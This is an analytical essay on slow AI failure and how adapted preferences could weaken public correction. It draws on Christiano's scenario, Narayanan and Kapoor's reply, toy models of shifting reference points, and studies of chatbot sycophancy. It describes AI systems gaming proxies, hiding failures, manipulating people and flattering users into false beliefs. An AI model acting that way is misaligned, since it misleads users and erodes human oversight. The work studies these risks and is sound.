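# How adapted preferences could weaken public correction of slow AI failure

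## Slow AI failure and the claim that slowness leaves time to correct it

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence often sort their scenarios by speed. In a sudden failure, a powerful system surprises its makers and quickly gains the upper hand over humanity, and nobody doubts afterwards that a disaster has happened. In a slow AI failure, people lose welfare or control through AI systems over years, with no single moment of disaster. This can happen without any system malfunctioning. A feed may hold people's attention, a customer-service system may close complaints, and a police department's software may lower the number of recorded crimes, all as their owners asked, while the things people cared about when they chose those targets get worse.

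Many people find slow AI failure less frightening than sudden failure because it seems to leave time to correct it. If things get a little worse each year, people can notice, complain and vote, and governments can pass laws or withdraw a harmful system. This depends on political feedback, the process by which harm leads people to demand a change and institutions to make one. But people get used to things. If their wants shift to fit whatever AI systems supply, they may complain less even as the harm grows, and the extra years may help less than expected.

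### Getting what can be measured

Much of the later writing on slow AI failure goes back to *What failure looks like*, a short essay by Paul Christiano (2019), who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano describes two failures. In one, systems that seek influence behave well only until people can no longer recover from a breakdown. The slow failure, "going out with a whimper", is the subject of Part I.

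Christiano distinguishes goals whose results can be measured quickly from goals whose results can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for can't do this, because no quick score shows whether the help was any good. Christiano also contrasts making a person feel less uncertain with adding to what the person knows, reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction with helping someone live a good life. The first goal in each pair is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the second. Proxies already get more effort than the things they stand for. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the ones that improve the measure.

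At first, the proxy and the goal improve together, but later the proxy improves without the goal. Christiano expects companies to deliver value as measured by profit, eventually mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators and stealing. In his scenario, police forces reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Legislators pass laws optimised to look as if they address real problems, and these laws eventually damage the public's ability to see the problems.

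In this story, people try to correct the failure, and at first they succeed. They spot a bad proxy, improve it, and add ad hoc restrictions against the worst abuse. But as the system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then hand the repairs to trial and error too, which again needs something easy to measure. By then, millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt at a fix.

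Christiano thinks there may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". In his scenario, people do get richer for a time, and the forces that take control away from them resemble familiar ones such as corporate lobbying. Educated people can argue in good faith about whether the purposes of AI systems are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. He gives no data and says that none of these concerns are new, but the scenario is useful because it shows how a society could go badly wrong while every published indicator looks fine.

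### The reply that gradual change leaves time

A common answer to such scenarios is that gradual change lets institutions learn. The fullest case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue mainly against people who expect superintelligence, so their answer to slow failure is spread across several parts of the essay.

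Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build on them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limit. After Edison opened his first central generating station, nearly forty years passed before electric power showed up in productivity figures, because the gains came only once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons, however fast the underlying methods improve.

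Decades leave room for correction, and the essay gives examples. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines all went through periods in which firms competed by skimping on safety, until regulators made them bear the costs. Regulators introduced circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part. For harms that nobody can foresee, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a concept they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. A resilient system can deal with harm, and can change while protecting "the core values and functions of the original system". In practice this means early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and support for the free press.

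Narayanan and Kapoor have held to this position since. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they summarized it as a causal claim that people have many points at which to intervene because a long chain of steps separates a new capability from its effect on society. They added that they should have said more clearly that resilience also applies to diffuse risks, which include slow failure. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that the changes would take "decades, not months or years" and that people have a lot of collective agency in shaping them.

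He does put a condition on this. Commenting on a chart from the AI developer Anthropic tracking how much of its research its models carry out, Narayanan wrote that human bottlenecks are good because they keep people in control. He thinks the balance could break if AI systems improved AI systems in a closed loop, and he would focus regulation on that risk.

The historical cases are mostly fires, explosions, crashes and poisoned food. People don't come to like these harms, so the cases may not show how well societies correct harms that people do come to like. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise a more difficult case, social media. Recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI, many people blame them for social ills, and regulators have been slow to act. The essay gives two reasons for the delay. First, investigators can usually trace the harm from a vehicle crash to the product, whereas researchers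 still disagree about what feeds do to people. Second, societies have had more than a century to develop expectations about transport safety, and in the early decades of the car, people didn't regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor say some future uses of AI will be more like transport and others more like social media.

A possible third reason, which isn't on their list, is that a great many people wanted the feeds by the time regulators took an interest.

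The reply also depends on governments being able to use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that resilience requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking. They name sclerosis in the US federal government as an obstacle and acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest. So by their account, slowness helps only if someone uses the time. They also regard systemic harms that accumulate, such as growing inequality or the erosion of social trust, as extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Even if that is right, it leaves open whether societies will correct such harms.

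### The erosion argument

Suppose the only bakery in a small town closes and the supermarket stocks soft sliced bread instead. People grumble for a year or two, but ten years later most of them prefer the sliced loaf, and their children find crust unpleasant. Their preferences adapted to the bread that was available, and hardly anyone compared the two and decided that the sliced one was better.

This is an adapted preference, a want that has shifted to fit what is available without the person having judged it better on good grounds. It is hard to tell such a want from one that a person has learned for good reasons. Adapted preferences matter politically because they can move people's reference point, the state of affairs against which they judge whether things have become worse. In the first year, people in the town judged the sliced loaf against the baker's, but their children judge it against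 last year's sliced loaf.

Townspeople might still support a limit on the salt in sliced bread. That is demand for regulation, public support for rules on something that stays in use. They no longer show demand for reversal, public support for undoing the change, which here would mean bringing a bakery back. A campaigner who sees strong demand for regulation may wrongly infer demand for reversal. Even those who tell a pollster that they'd like a bakery may never go to a meeting about it. The issue then has low salience, meaning that it has little effect on their votes and political effort. The few people who still drive to the next town for their bread are the dissenting minority, whose wants have not adapted. If the last baker in the region retires without an apprentice, the town has passed a point of no return, beyond which a correction is no longer feasible.

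Put AI systems in place of the supermarket and the erosion argument goes like this:

1. A slow failure contains no disaster that forces officials to act. Correction therefore depends on public demand, either for regulation or for reversal.
2. As AI systems spread, people come to want what those systems supply.
3. People seldom campaign against what they want. Demand for a correction therefore falls, while the harm goes on growing.
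4. The longer a failure takes, the more people adapt before it reaches the point of no return. Slowness therefore weakens correction.

The first step is too strong as it stands, because courts, insurers and specialist regulators sometimes act without any mass demand. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this point in their account of self-driving cars, in which Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. The step is more plausible for harms like those they attribute to social media, where it is hard to tell which product hurt whom. In such cases, courts and licensing offices have little evidence to act on, and politicians have little reason to act unless voters press them.

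Step 2 is an empirical claim that could hold for some AI services and fail for others. People may come to prefer a chatbot's agreeable company to that of candid friends, but they seem much less likely to come to prefer unemployment.

Step 3 requires a harm that remains a harm after people stop minding it. Without some standard apart from present wants, a defender of the supermarket can say that the town has the bread it likes and nothing has gone wrong. The adapted want must also concern the same thing as the harm. Someone may love an AI companion but resent the same company's data centre, electricity demand or effect on wages, and that resentment can support regulation.

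### A weak version and a strong one

Step 4 is ambiguous. "Slowness weakens correction" could mean that slowness leaves less time than it seems to (the weak version of the argument) or that a slower failure leaves less time than a faster one (the strong version). In an invented example that shows the difference, a fast failure reaches the point of no return in ten years and a slow one in thirty, and harm becomes noticeable a fifth of the way through each.

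| Case | Harm noticeable from | Demand fades in | Point of no return | Years in which a correction is both wanted and feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast failure | year 2 | does not fade | year 10 | 8 |
| Slow failure, no adaptation | year 6 | does not fade | year 30 | 24 |
| Slow failure, weak version | year 6 | year 20 | year 30 | 14 |
| Slow failure, strong version | year 6 | year 9 | year 30 | 3 |

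The second row represents the reassuring reply that slowness leaves time for correction. In the third row, adaptation shortens the public's time to respond by ten years, but slowness still helps because it leaves fourteen years rather than eight. In the last row, a faster failure would have left society more time to respond. If a legislature needs five years to pass and enforce a law, it has enough time in every row except the last.

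The weak version assumes only that public demand for correction fades somewhat before the point of no return. Someone who sees AI as normal technology could accept this and change little except the schedule. They would adopt the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend, but earlier, while people still remember what they are losing.

The strong version requires much more. It requires that people get used to a small change each year but not to a large one that arrives all at once. Adaptation also has to weaken correction faster than time improves it through such things as better research on the harm, more experienced regulators, and rival products. And the fast failure has to be slow enough for institutions to respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "pacing problem", in which traditional governance can't keep up with technology. If regulators need fifteen years, they can't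 respond to a ten-year failure in time however angry the public is, so the failure's greater speed is no longer an advantage. The strong version may hold for particular harms within some range of speeds, but it looks doubtful as a general law about AI even before considering the evidence.

The strong version matters more because, if it is true, slowing the spread of AI could make things worse unless something also keeps the public's reference point from moving. People who accept only the weak version should still welcome anything that slows the spread.

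### Christiano's scenario does without adapted preferences

The erosion argument differs from Part I because Christiano doesn't assume that people become content. He expects many of them to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, and he allows for "significant populist pushes for reform", which he thinks will fail because they won't be well directed. Some countries may really slow down, but they then fall behind economically and militarily, and looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals the whole system is optimized for. So in his scenario the public does demand reform, but the demand doesn't lead to a useful policy.

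When Christiano does describe people who are satisfied with a bad state of affairs, they are usually deceived. His investors put their profits towards changing the world, and advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have had an impact. The investors still want the impact, so they would be furious if they saw the accounts. A person with an adapted preference may accept the same kind of accounts as accurate and not mind. An auditor or a free press can help the investors, but it is not obvious that either does much for someone whose preferences have adapted.

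Reported life satisfaction, one of Christiano's own proxies, shows how the two problems could combine. At first the score rises while people's lives get no better by their own standards, and a careful interviewer could discover this. If their wants then adapt, the interviewer would find nothing wrong, because people would sincerely say they are satisfied. Their lives would still fall short of what they would once have wanted, but few of them would have any reason to mention it. They would then lose even the vague unease that Christiano relies on.

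The two arguments therefore need separate tests. Polls that show a worried and angry public are evidence against the erosion argument, at least for now, but not against Christiano's scenario, because he predicted the anger and doubted only that people would direct it at the right target.

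## How harm becomes public demand, and what changes when the standard of comparison moves

The erosion argument is about a chain of events between a harm and its correction, and people can adapt at one point in the chain without adapting at the others. Suppose a company that runs clinics lets an AI system deal with most of its patients, so that each year patients get a little less time with a doctor. If this does them harm, the political feedback that would correct it has seven steps:

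1. Harm. Doctors discover some illnesses later than they used to.
2. Perception. Patients notice that they see a doctor less.
3. Comparison. They judge this year's care against a reference point, such as the care they had five years ago.
4. Demand. People who find that care has got worse want a change. They may want a guaranteed minimum of time with a doctor (demand for regulation) or an end to the system (demand for reversal).
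5. Salience. Enough of them care enough to vote on it or pester a politician about it.
6. Policy. A legislature or a regulator acts.
7. Effect. Patients get more time with doctors, and their complaints die down.

Public correction fails if any one step fails. The patients may be quiet because their reference point has moved, because they never noticed the change, or because they noticed it but had bigger worries. A campaigner would need to respond differently in each case.

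### Noticing a slow trend

People can underrate a slow trend even when looking at a graph of it. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, showed 799 people a graph of the winters in an invented town from 1939 to 2019. Some saw each winter's average temperature, and the others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen. Both kinds of graph showed gradual trends of matched strength. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, and people who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6.

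In a second experiment, 73% of those who saw the lake data thought it showed a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperatures, though neither graph contained one. Liu and colleagues explain this with a statistical model. A small rise in a number that already goes up and down looks like ordinary variation, while a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like a break.

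Minutes with a doctor change gradually, like the temperatures, while having a doctor on duty at night is a yes-or-no matter, like the lake. Many of the losses in a slow AI failure would be gradual, so people would probably underrate them. But the effect is modest. People who saw temperatures still rated the impact above the middle of the scale, so a good graph seems to convey most of a gradual change. The bigger difficulty may be that nobody graphs these losses.

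People can also notice a change without connecting it to its cause. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports a survey of 1,605 people about the weather of 2022. Those who had lived through more record-breaking days rated the daytime heat as worse than in earlier years. Their belief in climate change was hardly any stronger, and the difference could have been due to chance.

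### The public as a thermostat

For the later steps, political scientists have a well-known model. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that switches the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when the room is warm enough. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P is the current level of some policy, P* is the level the public prefers, and R is how much more of it the public wants. If R is negative, people want less.

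Wlezien tested this on American government spending, using surveys that had asked people since 1973 whether the country spent too much, too little or about the right amount on things like defence, health and welfare. He subtracted the share who answered "too much" from the share who answered "too little" and compared the result with the money that Congress voted. Public demand for more spending fell when Congress voted more money and rose when it voted less. The test doesn't measure whether each voter knows the budget. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Stuart Soroka, who has developed the model further with Wlezien, accepts that research on how uninformed the public is has some merit, but says the public as a whole still often responds sensibly to changes in policy.

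Harm can enter the equation indirectly, through P*, the preferred level. Wlezien assumed that the preferred level of defence spending would rise and fall with the Soviet threat, which he measured by how many Americans told pollsters that they disliked Russia. Harm from AI could work in the same way, with people preferring stricter rules the more harm they feel.

R can also fall because the preferred level drifts. Suppose we could measure the strictness of rules on the clinics' AI system from 0 to 100. The current rules stand at 20 and the public prefers 60, so R is 40 and politicians hear about it. R falls to zero if legislators tighten the rules to 60, or if patients get used to the system until they prefer 20. Pollsters usually ask whether there should be more or less of something than there is now, and in both cases people would answer "about right". To find out which has happened, pollsters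 have to ask what people would choose if they could start again, or track something other than R.

The public's preferred level of spending changes over time. In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) studied American opinion on education, the environment, health and welfare, with spending data for 1976 to 2019. As the economy grew, the public wanted more social spending at any given level of spending. They infer that the preferred level rose substantially over these decades. Preferences can therefore shift towards higher demands as well as lower ones, and a public that gets richer may come to expect more protection from its government.

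The same study contains some evidence against complete adaptation. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found that when total social spending rose, support for more of it fell, after controlling for economic growth. The result held when they also controlled for the president's party, so people weren't only reacting to who held the White House. If people simply came to prefer whatever the government was doing, P* would follow P, and R wouldn't respond to policy at all. Instead, the public kept its own standard in these areas for forty years. Education was an exception, with no reliable response to spending.

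This may not carry over fully to AI. Newspapers report spending figures every year, and a defence budget is much easier to follow than the rules for a clinic's AI system. Wlezien expected his model to work only where a policy is clearly defined and salient, and wrote that in some areas the public may not respond to policy at all. Van Hauwaert and colleagues suggest that where an issue isn't salient, people are more likely to go by the general direction of government or the party in power.

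The last step has another weakness. Both studies used the sums that Congress voted rather than the money that agencies later spent, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues say Congress's decisions drive media coverage and the public's response. People therefore react to the announcement of a policy, perhaps before it has had any effect. If you hold a candle under a thermostat, the heating goes off and the house stays cold. A law on clinics that sounds strict but changes nothing could reduce public demand in the same way. Christiano feared something similar from legislators who optimize for looking as if they address a problem, and it could happen without adapted preferences.

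### A model with a moving reference point

The thermostat model leaves out time. A small model with a moving reference point can show when demand would arrive. The one below is invented for illustration, and its numbers are not estimates.

Let harm H grow by g points a year, so that after t years

H = gt

People judge the harm against a reference point B, the level of harm they have come to regard as normal. It starts at zero and follows H:

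dB/dt = a(H − B)

Here a is the rate of adaptation. With a = 0.2 a year, the reference point moves towards the actual level of harm at a rate of a fifth of the remaining distance per year. What people feel is the gap, H − B. Each year the harm adds g points to the gap, and adaptation takes away a times whatever the gap is at the time. The gap grows fast at first and then more and more slowly, because the larger it is the more adaptation takes away. Solving the equation gives

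felt gap = (g/a)(1 − e^(−at))

The felt gap approaches g/a but never reaches it, even if harm keeps growing for a century. Suppose the gap must reach some threshold T before people demand change strongly enough for institutions to act. If g/a ≤ T, or equivalently g ≤ aT, that demand never comes.

The table shows what happens when harm grows at four speeds, with a = 0.2 a year, T = 10 and a point of no return at H = 16. In the last column the reference point stays at zero, so people feel the whole harm.

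| Harm grows by (points a year) | Demand comes after (years) | Point of no return after (years) | Years to spare | Years to spare if the reference point never moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.3 | too late by 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 2 | never | 8.0 | none | 3.00 |

If the reference point never moves, the public demands correction when harm H reaches 10, and the point of no return comes when H reaches 16. If harm grows by g points a year, the public has 6/g years between the two. Slower growth always leaves more time, which is the simplest form of the argument that slow failure is less worrying.

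With a moving reference point, slowing the harm from 8 points a year to 5 still helps a little. Slowing it from 5 to 3 makes things worse, and the public now asks for a correction about two months after it has stopped being feasible. At 2 points a year it never asks. We can find the turning point exactly. If N is the level of harm at the point of no return, the time to spare is

N/g + (1/a) ln(1 − aT/g)

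People have the most time when the harm grows at g = aTN/(N − T), which is about 5.3 points a year with these numbers. Above that speed, slowing the harm gives people more time, though less than it would if their reference point stood still. This is the weak version of the erosion argument. Below that speed, slowing the harm further leaves them less time, which is the strong version. Below about 3.1 points a year, public demand arrives too late or not at all.

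The model supports the strong version at some speeds of harm and refutes it at others. It also doesn't assume that people treat small changes differently from big ones, which the strong version seemed to require. People in the model adapt to all changes at the same proportional rate, and fast harm outpaces their adaptation.

The model's exact numbers aren't meaningful, but a few of its features don't depend on them, and three changes show how its result could fail.

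Rapid adaptation matters much more when institutions are slow. Even at the best speed, the public has only about eight months to spare, so a legislature that takes five years to pass and enforce a law would fail at every speed in the table. With a fixed reference point, the same legislature could cope with any harm that grows by 1.2 points a year or less. The greatest possible time to spare is proportional to 1/a, so if people adapted at half the rate, they would have about sixteen months.

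Harm may also speed up. If it grows by a constant percentage each year, the felt gap settles at a constant share of the harm and so grows without limit. Demand then comes eventually at any rate of growth. With the same a, T and N, though, demand comes before the point of no return only if harm doubles about every two years or faster.

Harm may also come in jumps. Suppose it rises by 12 points in a single scandal and stays there. The felt gap starts at 12, above the threshold of 10, and shrinks as people get used to the new situation. After about eleven months it falls below 10 and the public stops demanding action, although the harm is as great as on the first day. Campaigners who hope a scandal will get a slow failure corrected therefore need to have their bill ready when the scandal breaks.

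The model also leaves out factors that help correction. Research on the harm improves over time, which should lower T, and some people's reference points don't move. Some losses are also so obvious that no one gets used to them.

### When people adapt only in part

That last point needs a change to the model. Someone can get used to a noisy road without ever becoming quite indifferent to it. Let people discount only a share c of what they have come to regard as normal:

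felt gap = H − cB

Setting c = 1 gives full adaptation again, and with c = 0 the reference point has no effect. For any value in between, people always feel part of the harm. Because the harm keeps growing, the felt gap eventually passes any threshold, and public demand follows.

Public demand for correction may come too late, and the slower failure is again the worse one. With c = 0.8 and harm growing by 2 points a year, demand comes after about 8.6 years and the point of no return after 8. If harm grows by 1 point a year, demand comes after about 30 years and the point of no return after 16.

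With c = 0.3, by contrast, harm that grows by 1 point a year produces demand after about 12 years, nearly four years before the point of no return, and slower harm leaves even more time. Demand comes in time at every speed of harm if c is below 1 − T/N, which is 0.375 with these numbers, but if people adapt more completely than that, it comes too late when harm grows slowly enough.

Much of the disagreement over the strong version is therefore about c, the share of a harm that people eventually stop counting. The rate a gets more attention, perhaps because it is easier to measure. A small c removes the problem, while a small a with complete adaptation only confines it to slower failures.

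### How fast reference points move

The best measurement of such a rate comes from Twitter posts about the weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, collected 2.18 billion posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts that mentioned the weather in each county and week, then compared the counts with that week's temperature, the 1981 to 1990 normal for the place and season, and the temperatures of the previous fifteen years.

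People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year. But after more than five straight years of unusual cold in the same season, people in a county no longer remarked on it. Remarks about unusual heat faded even faster, although Moore and colleagues had less data on heat and that estimate is less precise. From this pattern they inferred that people compare current weather with that of roughly two to eight years ago, and that the years two to four back count most.

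When harm grows steadily in the model, the reference point eventually trails it by 1/a years, which is five years for a = 0.2. A lag of two years would mean a = 0.5, and a lag of eight years would mean a = 0.125. With T = 10, the fastest growth in harm that never produces demand would then be somewhere between 1.25 and 5 points a year. That range is wide, and nobody knows whether people get used to shorter doctor's visits at the same rate as they get used to unusually warm weather.

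Moore and colleagues also applied their estimate to high-emissions climate projections for the 21st century. The warming becomes very large relative to 1981–2010 but stays only slightly above zero relative to the moving standard, and in 26% of years people would find the weather cooler than they expected. The ceiling of g/a applies here too. If a place warms by 0.05 degrees a year and people compare the weather with five years ago, they feel a quarter of a degree of warming, however many decades it continues.

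The study measures remarks, which are only part of step 2. On the link to politics, Moore and colleagues cite earlier research finding that policy tends to advance in short periods of public attention, which fading remarks would make shorter. They found that belief in climate change was stronger in counties that had been warm relative to the moving standard, even after allowing for total warming since the 1980s, but they call that result initial. They also caution that storms, droughts and floods may be harder to normalize than average temperatures. Their data cover less than three years of posts, so they inferred the adjustment over five or ten years by comparing places with different temperature histories.

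Reference points can also move in an older and slower way, from one generation to the next. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural state and measures losses from there. When the next generation starts, the stocks are smaller, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. This can happen without anyone forgetting the earlier stocks, because the scientists who may remember them retire.

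If the reference point trailed by about thirty years, roughly a working life, a would be about 0.03. In the model, the time to spare could reach nearly four years, against eight months at a = 0.2. A harm remembered until the people who experienced it die leaves much more time for correction than one they forget in five years. Moore and colleagues stress that the change they found is much faster than generational turnover. Which speed is closer for AI may differ from case to case. Adults who remember long visits to the doctor can compare the AI system with them, which children who have only known the AI system can't do.

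### Do people respond less to gradual change?

Rates of adaptation matter to the argument only if gradual change draws a weaker response than sudden change of the same size. Offerman and van der Veen (2015), in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, paid people a subsidy for contributing to a common pot that benefited everyone, and raised the subsidy either quickly or very gradually. Speed made little difference when the subsidy rose only to an intermediate level. When it rose to a high level, the quick increase had a strong effect on contributions and the gradual one only a modest effect. The experiment supports the general idea that the speed of a change can affect how people respond to it, but it is weaker evidence for the claim about harm, because a subsidy is a benefit and the participants were deciding how much to contribute.

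Research on democratic backsliding, the step-by-step erosion of democracy by elected politicians, comes closer. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2021) presents a formal model in which voters dislike every breach of democratic norms, but each breach lowers their reference point by making them more pessimistic about what comes next. Voters then hold the politician to a lower standard, so backsliding can happen even though he and most voters dislike it. In the clinic example, patients would stop complaining about shorter visits because they had come to expect none at all. Such a reference point could fall faster than harm rises, which the simple model above doesn't allow.

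Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested the effect of the order of events in an experiment with 4,234 Americans. Each read, step by step, about an imaginary state governor who shared their party and policy views, and could vote to remove the governor after each step. Some governors broke democratic norms, mildly at first and then more seriously. Others committed the same breaches starting with the worst. For comparison, some governors made controversial decisions but broke no democratic norm.

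Respondents were quicker to remove governors who started with severe breaches. This counts against the idea, which Yeung draws from Grillo and Prato, that a politician can begin with a shock and then look good against the lowered standard. It fits the erosion argument better, since gradual worsening delayed the response. But voters with a fixed reference point would show the same delay. Suppose they act once the total damage reaches 3. With breaches of 1, 2 and 3, they act after the second, and with breaches of 3, 2 and 1, after the first. Respondents who saw a severe breach early also had better evidence of what the governor intended, which could explain their quicker response.

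The other result looks harder to reconcile with the strong version. Most respondents were eventually willing to remove a governor who broke the norms step by step, even one from their own party. Perhaps they adapted only in part, but the experiment may also have been too short for anyone to adapt, since a survey takes minutes and the reference points in the weather study took years to move. The breaches were also easy to notice because respondents were given a list of them.

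### Not noticing a loss and wanting the new state

Moore and colleagues saw two possible reasons why remarks about unusual temperatures faded. People might have found ways of coping, such as air conditioning, so that the heat no longer hurt them. Or they might still have been suffering but no longer been surprised. To distinguish the two, the researchers looked at the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. In a UC Davis news release, Moore said, "People seem to be getting used to changes they'd prefer to avoid."

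The Twitter users in Frances Moore's study had a reference point that moved, but they hadn't come to prefer the heat. Many would presumably have taken the old summers back if offered them. By this report's definition they didn't have adapted preferences, yet their political feedback was weaker.

The erosion argument can start from that alone. Its second step is that people come to want what AI systems supply, but the model above works just as well if they merely stop noticing. In Grillo and Prato's theory, backsliding happens even though voters dislike it throughout.

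The difference matters a lot for correction, however. People who have stopped noticing a loss still want what they lost, and someone can appeal to that want to prompt a correction. A newspaper can print a graph of how much time doctors have spent with patients over twenty years, or an old patient can describe what a visit used to be like. Such reminders move the reference point back. In the model, B returns towards zero and all the accumulated harm becomes visible at once, which could produce a sudden demand for correction after a long silence.

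People who want the new state will be untroubled by the same graph, and some will oppose the correction because they would see it as a loss. The writer George Monbiot gives an example in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*. He says sheep have stripped much of Britain of its birds and insects, and that British conservation now works to preserve sheep farming because people regard the result as natural. Monbiot campaigns against sheep farming, and many people who love the bare hills would say they have compared them with forest and prefer the hills. Still, his example shows how a shifted baseline can gain defenders.

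In the thermostat model, fading attention can reduce demand for stricter rules to zero, but only a change in what people want can make it negative. Suppose the clinics' rules are at 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, and R is the level a patient prefers minus the current level. A patient who has stopped noticing the loss may prefer the current 20, so R is zero. A patient who has come to like the system, and finds human doctors slow and awkward, may prefer 10. R is then −10, and politicians hear from a voter who wants weaker rules.

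## How people come to want what AI systems supply

A patient may come to prefer the clinics' AI system to a human doctor for several reasons. The company may have tuned the system to whatever patients rate highly, or the patient may have formed a habit of using it. Human doctors may have become so rare that few people can still compare the two. Or the stories, advice and conversations around the patient may have changed what people expect of a doctor. Researchers have tested the first two explanations in experiments, mostly with chatbots. The best evidence on how fast preferences change when people lose the comparison comes from Germany after reunification. The cultural explanation is so far only an argument.

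### Selection by approval

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings. People compare two answers or press a thumbs-up button, and engineers use these judgments to train a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people will like better. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Training therefore rewards whatever pleases people when they rate it, including flattery. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and praise them more than the facts warrant.

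In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all 2,000 writers were in the wrong, but the models on average took the writer's side in 51% of cases. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a less agreeable one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

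Many people still prefer a chatbot that affirms their views after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot, one that affirmed their views, one neutral and one that challenged them. Of the participants, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

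Ordinary chatbots may already be about as pleasing as flattery can make them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a deliberately objective chatbot lower on respect and satisfaction than an ordinary assistant or either of two flattering versions. The ordinary assistant's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the flattering versions. But people exchanged about as many messages with the objective chatbot as with the others, so liking it less didn't make them stop using it sooner, at least within one conversation.

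Selection by approval could fail if people recognized the flattery and minded it. They do recognize it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly flattering chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.3 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. It is less clear whether they mind. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who stopped trusting its feedback because it approved of everything, and others who valued the approval as emotional support.

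### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a person's real values can't be determined from a transcript, they measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs by confirming their theory about a government plot, their value judgments by judging whether their boyfriend is a bad person, or their actions by writing their break-up message.

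An AI model first removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then used written criteria to rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three forms. Occasionally asking for the chatbot's opinion on a moral question counted as mild, and systematically leaving moral judgment to it counted as severe. In a check against human raters, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test when there are only four levels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise.

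Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in around 40% of all conversations.

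Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, Sharma and colleagues studied the trend over time using a sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the increase. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether it came from the new models Anthropic released around June, from users becoming readier to confide in a chatbot, or from a change in who sent in ratings.

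In the same sample, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three forms. Approval fell below average where users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice or moral verdicts against their own values. But it stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them.

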